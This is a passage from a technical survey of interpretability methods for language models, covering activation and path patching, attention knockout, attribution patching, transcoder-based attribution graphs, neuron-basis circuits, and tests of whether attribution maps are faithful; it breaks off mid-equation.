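| C needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| C needs either A or B | Answer restored | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". If the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring the head's original output doesn't recover the prediction, because "Peace" is still missing. In the original run, replacing the head's output with its output from the random words destroys the prediction. Restoring the neuron's original value is enough to recover the prediction, because that value already reflects both words. Restoring a late component can therefore work without showing which earlier steps produced its value.

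### Path patching and the Mary and John circuit

Patching a head's output affects every later component that reads it. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections. To test the path from one head to another, Wang and colleagues replaced the first head's output only along routes to the second that ran through the residual stream and feed-forward blocks, not through other heads. Everything after the second head then ran as usual.

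Path patching can distinguish two arrangements of components A and B that look identical in ordinary patching. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backward, taking the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

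| Path patched | Heads it revealed | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Head to logits | 3 name-movers, 2 negative name-movers | Raise or lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Head to the name-movers' queries | 4 S-inhibition heads | Turn the name-movers away from "John" |
| Head to the S-inhibition heads' values | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
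| Head to the induction heads' keys | Previous-token heads | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Head to logits, with the name-movers removed | 8 backup name-movers | Take over the copying |

They then tested what the heads do. When they passed the vectors of names through a name-mover's value and output matrices, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they patched in outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs for a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This is the main evidence that these heads pass along a name's position more than the name itself.

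When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the model kept 87% of its usual logit difference of 3.56. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so a close match isn't enough to identify the right circuit. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set they found produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

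The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model assigned "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added another "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

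Simpler experiments would have missed much of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They found at most one of the three name-mover heads.

### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, an intervention that needs no second prompt. It prevents one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. The attention weight between them becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

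"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" applies attention knockout, which blocks attention from one token position to another, to factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". The subject is "Beats Music", and the other words give the relation. Information blocked at only one layer could get through at the next, so the paper blocks attention across a window of 9 layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 layers in the 28-layer GPT-J. It then moves the window up through the model and records how much the probability of the answer falls.

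Blocking the last position from reading the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from reading the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and these drops came in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

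Geva and colleagues suggest that the last position uses the relation to pick one fact out of the many stored at the subject. In 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer wrote to the last position a vector whose top token was the final answer. When they blocked the subject positions, the share fell to 30.2%. The heads did more than copy a ready answer, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens decoded from the subject's vector.

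Knockout misses information that moved between the two positions before the blocked window. How facts reach the subject position may also differ between models. In GPT-2, cancelling the early feed-forward blocks removed about 88% of the subject-related words from that position's top tokens, while cancelling attention removed less than 30%. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject.

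### Connections between every pair of tokens

In a one-week project in 2023, two interpretability students blocked attention between every pair of tokens in a prompt, one pair at a time. They set the weights to zero after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same. They then drew the ten connections whose removal changed the logit difference most, with green for those that helped the right answer and red for those that hurt it.

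The known circuit predicts five main connections for the Mary and John sentence in GPT-2 small. Four appeared: from "Mary" and the second "John" to the final "to", from the first "John" to "went", and from "went" to the second "John". The fifth, between the two occurrences of "John", had an effect of only 0.1 and was not in the top ten. A red arrow ran from the first "John" to the final "to", perhaps because a name-mover sometimes copies the wrong name.

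Other arrows made little sense, such as one from "When" to "and". The students suspected general damage to the model, which they called hemorrhage. Since "and" is the third token, blocking one earlier token removes much of the information available to it. They tried a gentler intervention, replacing the information passed between two tokens with information from a sentence with three other names. The strange arrows disappeared, which supports their suspicion.

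They also tested a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, on a Python program of more than 500 tokens. The model had to complete a function call with the variable of the right type. Apart from the variable's name, hardly any single token mattered much. When they blocked whole lines instead of single tokens, the lines that defined the function and the variable had strong arrows to the call. Information in long prompts may therefore be spread over many tokens, none of which is essential. The project covered only a few prompts, though, and left some of the arrows between lines unexplained.

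### Attribution patching

Each activation patch requires a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to patch for a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches at once.

Let $f(a)$ be the logit difference as a function of one activation, with everything else in the altered run held fixed. The activation is $a$ in the altered run and $a'$ in the clean run. The true effect of the patch is $f(a') - f(a)$. Close to $a$, a straight line with the same slope approximates $f$, so

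$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \nabla f(a)$$

The two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. For a 100-token prompt, patching each head of GPT-2 XL at each position would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times as fast.

The approximation is more accurate for small changes. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it worked well for the outputs of individual heads and badly for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward block. Kramár and colleagues identify two other ways it can miss an important component.

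Gradient-based estimates of a patch's effect can fail when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first position's score is 5 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.993. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is then only about 0.0066. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the weight falls by 0.99, but a linear estimate from the slope gives a fall of only 0.07. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. The problem may matter less when a patch replaces a large part of the model's state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports experiments in which swapping a whole internal state still had 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

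The other source of error is cancellation. If a component raises the logit difference by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the 9 by 10% reduces the estimated effect to 0.1. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, removing the gradient through one layer at a time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They also recommend using attribution patching only to shortlist components, then running actual patching on the top candidates.

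The size of the errors depends on the model and task. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real patching for the five components with the largest effects. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 20% for choosing between names and 53% for recalling facts. Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity.

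Zhang and Wang therefore add a term for the curvature of $f$, which takes one more backward pass. This cut the error on names from 20% to 8%, and splitting the change into five steps cut it to 4%. On facts, even the five-step version only reduced the error from 53% to 49%. In one small model, the single-step correction doubled the error because the change was too large for it.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use the fact that many of the errors on a prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. With the same amount of compute, this reduced the error by up to 26% compared with using all the exact patches on the highest-scoring components.

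Attribution patching can get the sign of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with real patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change, but real patching gave a negative effect.

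### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by running path patching and inspecting heads by hand. Automated circuit discovery treats the model as a graph and uses patching to find and remove the connections that don't matter for a task. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced the real patches with attribution patching and removed the connections with the lowest scores. Their circuits were better than those from earlier automated methods, even though the individual scores were inaccurate. Real patching explained only 27% of the variation in the scores, which were about twice as large as they should have been. Pruning can tolerate these errors because it needs only a rough ranking of the connections.

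A newer method, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns a score for every component to decide which ones to keep. At each training step, it chooses a random number $k$, leaves the activations of roughly the top $k$ components unchanged, and replaces the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Training on many values of $k$ produces one ranking that works for circuits of any size.

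The method came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the logit difference a circuit preserves at different sizes, and a circuit can score above 1 by favouring the right answer more than the full model does. Leaving out heads that reduce the logit difference, such as the negative name-movers, can therefore improve a circuit's score while making it a less complete account of the model.

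### Choosing what to put in

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the Mary and John sentence, each of which tests something else. These are versions of four of them:

| Names in the altered sentence | What differs from "Mary and John … John" |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
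| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Bob | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether one is repeated |

They recommend small changes for exploring, since these narrow down what a component tracks, and broad ones for confirming a complete circuit.

The replacement should also be something the model could plausibly compute. Some earlier work altered prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. When Zhang and Nanda tested factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching the middle feed-forward blocks was two to five times as large with noise as with a swapped subject. On the Mary and John task, noise also made one duplicate-token head that normally helps the model appear to hurt it. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, so Zhang and Nanda suspect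 that the noise broke the mechanism they were trying to measure. Swapping names keeps the prompt ordinary, but a patched run still combines activations from two prompts, and that combination may never occur naturally.

### Components that compensate

Removing a component can also change what other components do, as with the backup name-movers in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that other layers compensated for a removed attention layer even in models trained without dropout. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that work was about 70%. At that rate, removing a component that adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

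Removing several components together can reveal the redundancy, but the experimenter must guess which ones to combine, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each added component. Attribution patching may identify a backup head that real patching misses. Nanda explains that the head's response can cancel out over the full change even if its slope is steep at the start.

Like a graph of flow routes, a heat map of contributions leaves the model intact, so it doesn't trigger compensation. But it can't establish why the name-movers attend so little to "John". Wang and colleagues established this by patching the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name-movers' queries, which moved attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

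## Attribution graphs built from learned features

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Contribution tracing could show which heads moved information from "Dallas" to the last position, and patching could confirm that the answer depended on it. Neither method would normally show whether the heads moved "Dallas", "Texas" or "Austin", because both usually treat the vector at a position as one object. That vector can hold the city's name, its state and its region added together. To find out what moved, an analyst has to split the vector into parts with recognisable meanings.

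### From neurons to transcoders

Anthropic (2023) rejected the model's own neurons, the most obvious units of analysis, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features:

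$$a_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad x \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

The encoder vector $e_i$ and the number $b_i$ determine how active feature $i$ is, and the decoder vector $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the sum. Training keeps the sum close to $x$ while pushing most activations $a_i$ to zero. Since only a few features are active at a time, there can be many more features than numbers in $x$. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and listing the tokens it promotes.

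A sparse autoencoder describes a vector but doesn't show how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that its features typically combine extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it is hard to isolate how one feature affects another through a feed-forward block. They instead use transcoders, which also have sparse features but take the block's input and predict its output. An analyst can then replace the block with the transcoder and trace through its features.

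*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder on a model whose true features are known, and reports that the transcoder did better on every metric in every configuration. The sparse autoencoder's output vectors had an average similarity to the true ones of only 0.365 to 0.469, where 1 is a perfect match, even though it had enough features to represent them all. However, this model is sparse by design, and real feed-forward blocks may be less so.

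In a plain transcoder, each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. Transformers often strengthen the same information over several layers, which fills a graph with near-copies of one feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

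$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the block at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that those features write to layer $\ell$.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", plain transcoders gave a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed these steps into features in layer 1, which made the graph easier to read. The plain transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph hides. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph matches the model's output but misrepresents how the model produces it.

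### Building the graph

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. When it replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the top next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which were all prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

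A replacement that is wrong half the time would be a poor guide, so they correct it separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its activations.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoder features.
3. At each layer and position, add an error node equal to the block's real output minus the features' output.
4. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values.

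The corrected model gives exactly the original output on this prompt, although it may respond differently when an experimenter changes something. Its attribution graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error nodes and output logits. An edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\mathsf T} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

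where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The frozen Jacobian $J_\ell$ describes how a vector written at the source's position reaches the target through the residual stream and attention heads, without passing through any other feature. The sum runs over the layers between the two features.

Suppose the source feature has an activation of 3 and writes the vector (2, 1) per unit of activation at a single layer. An attention head with a weight of 0.5 copies this vector to the target's position as (1, 0.5). Its dot product with the target's encoder vector, (0.8, 0.4), is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, so the edge has a weight of 3 × 1 = 3.

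With attention frozen, everything between two features in the replacement model is linear, so a target node's total input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. This result applies only to the replacement model on one prompt. Attribution patching, by contrast, only estimates effects, but it does so in the original model.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's inputs to sum to one, which gives a table $A$. It then adds up paths of every length:

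$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose one feature supplies 0.5 of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 0.4 of a logit's input. If the first also supplies 0.1 of the logit's input directly, its total influence on the logit is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default setting typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

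Many of the remaining nodes play the same role. In a graph that explains how the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers merge the three features into one supernode. They group features by hand, according to the role each plays on that prompt.

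Attribution graphs can also explain targets other than logits. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same construction to explain how far an internal vector points along a concept's direction.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such a graph for the Dallas prompt. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features. The model therefore seems to work out the state first and then its capital, although a shortcut operates alongside this two-step process.

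To test this in the original model, the researchers inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

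They then built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found "California" features where "Texas" had been. When they inhibited the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because knowing only that "Dallas" influenced "Austin" would give no reason to expect that answer. Swaps to places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this computation.

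The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the change in output. Lindsey and colleagues held activations before a chosen layer at values set by the intervention, so changes in features before that layer had to match the graph's direct edges. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

Features can also reveal information that the prompt's words don't suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Tracing back from "rabbit" led to the line break between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word's probabilities only when the researchers did it at the line break. An attribution map could have marked the line break as important, but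 the token itself wouldn't have revealed a planned rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined.

### What the graphs leave out

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

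Reconstruction error is one cause of failure. The graph represents it with error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Error nodes are most common on unusual text, which the transcoder reconstructs badly. When a request for malware was written with scrambled letters and capitals, almost all the nodes at its tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal features back to the request.

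Another problem is that the graphs include only active features, but an answer may also depend on suppressed ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, familiar names turn off "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits these features, although their suppression helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without a suitable comparison, an analyst would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

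Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so each "say during" feature must represent something more specific. Larger transcoders made this problem worse, even though they reconstruct more of the computation. Supernodes hide the problem on one prompt but make it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

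Labels can also be wrong. For additions of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check a feature on all 10,000 problems. They found that a feature they had labeled as detecting sums ending in 5 actually detects a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Most labels can't be checked this way because most concepts have no complete list of cases.

Because attribution graphs are built with attention frozen, their most basic omission is why the model attends to particular tokens. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to that name. The interventions used to check these graphs also hold attention fixed, so they can't explain it either.

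### Explaining attention with features

UNPACK explains attention scores by splitting queries and keys into the outputs of earlier components. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split them into features instead. If $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of feature $i$ at the position that attends, and $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of feature $j$ at the position it reads from, the score before softmax is

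$$q \cdot k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(u_i^{\mathsf T} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers attention. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so the analyst sorts them by size and reads the largest.

The analyst must also know which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, the number of head sequences an edge can pass through grows exponentially with the number of layers between its two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses at most one attention layer, so they can compute each head's share of the edge. However, this method loses the linearity that transcoders give to edges through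 feed-forward blocks.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that contribute to the answer attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. A "name of an aunt or uncle" feature is active on the first "Sally" because earlier heads connected it to "Aunt". When the researchers reduced that feature only in the attention-score calculations of the relevant heads, about 3 to 10% of all heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that some heads normally compensate for the change.

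Another example was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph showed only that the model copied "B" from the correct option. In the new analysis, attention heads attended to "correct answer" features on that option's tokens, and moving those features to another option shifted the model's choice. But error nodes obscured how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

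In one case, the explanation depended on which head carried an edge. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" fed the features behind the answer, with no clear difference that explained the result. But one set of heads attended more strongly when the colour matched the fruit, and another did so when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished a correct sum from an incorrect one, so they may check agreement more generally.

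How much a head attends to a position depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own, because softmax makes positions compete. A position can get the most attention because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the negative terms that lower scores but have no automatic way to find the important ones. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for small sets of directions in which queries and keys vary together and try to identify the concept behind each set.

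### Labelling graphs automatically

Grouping the nodes of one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to group them instead. The model first describes each feature from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. The cost ranged from about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features to about 60 cents for a graph of 585.

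The researchers compared the results with human groupings of features in 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one test, a language model had to use a group's description to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. In the other, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the group's features.

| Grouping | Correct feature chosen | Correct passages chosen | Features per group |
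|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The first test favours the automatic method, which formed its groups from the same kind of feature descriptions that appear in the test. The test that uses passages is fairer, and the two methods did about equally well on it. Neither test checks whether the features in a group do the same job in the computation.

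Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. Their method found a group of features for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. In two others it missed such features although they were present, and in the remaining one the pruned graph contained none. Setting the group's features to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. The two-step mechanism is therefore not unique to the Dallas prompt or to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

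Open-ended searching was less productive. The researchers labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a stronger model select ten for review, and found two interesting ones. In one, features for rivers were active as the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the model continued the text, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River.

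The method uses only feature descriptions and ignores each feature's layer and position and the edges between features. This limitation matters most in arithmetic, where the method's labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

### Neurons as nodes

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and every feature it learns is an approximation. In 2026, several groups argued that the original neurons could be used instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method on these neurons. Because neurons are nonlinear, edges between them need a propagation rule. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses RelP, which turns each nonlinear step into a fixed multiplication.

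*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata's preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and found that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and notes that the new figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

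The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron tested. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. The second result is better evidence of the descriptions' precision, because random text is an easy comparison.

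*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both when the model recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it recalls John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Each attribution graph covers one prompt, so a neuron with several unrelated roles can still be a clear node if it plays only one of them on that prompt and its label fits.

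One possible objection to using neurons instead of learned features is that there are too many of them. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for every token, while the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features across all its layers. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the transcoder also reproduces its model less accurately. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

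Direct comparisons of graphs built from neurons and from transcoders have given mixed results. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than either kind of transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* later measured, on 30 prompts, how much of the influence on the output could be traced back to input tokens without ending at an error node. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders beat neurons and another did not. Keeping every neuron gives a perfect score because nothing is approximated, but the graph is much larger. The same paper argues that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. If so, the two approaches differ less than the debate suggests.

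Facts also remain spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. The nodes of a neuron graph may therefore need grouping even if each one is readable on its own. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

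### Ranking features without a graph

Identifying which features contribute to a behaviour does not require computing the edges between them. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method for doing this with sparse autoencoder features. They take one prompt to which a model has given both an unwanted reply and an acceptable one. For each reply, they use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the reply's probability, then rank the features by the difference between the two estimates.

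Suppose a feature scores 0.9 for the unwanted reply and 0.2 for the acceptable one. The difference of 0.7 ranks it above a feature that scores 1.5 for both, which may only reflect the topic. The ranking is a first-order estimate, so the top features still need testing by steering. It also doesn't show which words of the prompt activated a feature, or the steps between that feature and the reply. But it needs no transcoder, pruning or supernodes, and it can cover a whole reply, whereas an attribution graph usually explains one token.

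Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved toward more immediate uses, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus used to be a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

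## Measuring whether an attribution map is right

An attribution map can highlight the words a person would have chosen and still be wrong about which words the model relied on. A classifier that calls "great gift but expensive" a positive review may have relied on "great", or it may have learned that people who mention gifts tend to write good reviews. Researchers call a map plausible if it agrees with human judgement and faithful if it agrees with the model's behaviour. Shilpika and colleagues trace this distinction to ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers.

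Some evaluations still measure only plausibility. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (*DMDINTEL*, 2026) asked GPT-4.1 to rank the words in each sentence by their importance to its label, then scored attribution methods for three other models by how well they matched these rankings. The rankings agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators. But a method that copied GPT-4.1's rankings without using the tested model would get a perfect score.

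The sanity checks developed for image models catch maps that don't depend on the model's weights, but a map can pass them and still be inaccurate. To test accuracy, researchers change the input and check whether the output changes as the map predicts.

### Deletion and recovery

A deletion test removes the tokens that a map ranks highest. If the map is right, the model's original prediction should become much less probable. A recovery test keeps only those tokens, and the model should still make the same prediction. Experimenters usually repeat both tests with different numbers of tokens and average the results.

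Given the five-token prompt "The capital of France is", a model might assign "Paris" a probability of 80%. Map A ranks the tokens "France", "capital", "of", "is", "The", while map B ranks them "is", "capital", "The", "of", "France". The table shows made-up probabilities of "Paris", in percent, after removing or keeping the top-ranked tokens.

| Number of top tokens | A: removed | A: kept | B: removed | B: kept |
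|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 66 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 74 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 50 | 27 | 2 |

Subtracting the deletion average from the recovery average gives a combined score of 48 for map A and −25 for map B. A negative score means the lowest-ranked tokens supported the prediction better than the highest-ranked ones.

The two tests can disagree when information is redundant, as can restoring and breaking a component in activation patching. If a prompt mentions France twice, removing one mention may have little effect, although either mention alone would be enough to recover the answer.

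### Comparing methods on Llama 3.1

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses both tests to compare nine attribution methods, including a new one, LTP. LTP starts with the unembedding vector of the predicted word, which is the direction that raises the word's logit in the final vector. It carries this direction back through the layers and finds, for each position, the direction in the residual stream that would raise the same logit:

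$$t^{\ell} = t^{\ell+1} + g_{\ell}\big(t^{\ell+1}\big), \qquad S_i = x_i \cdot t_i^{0}$$

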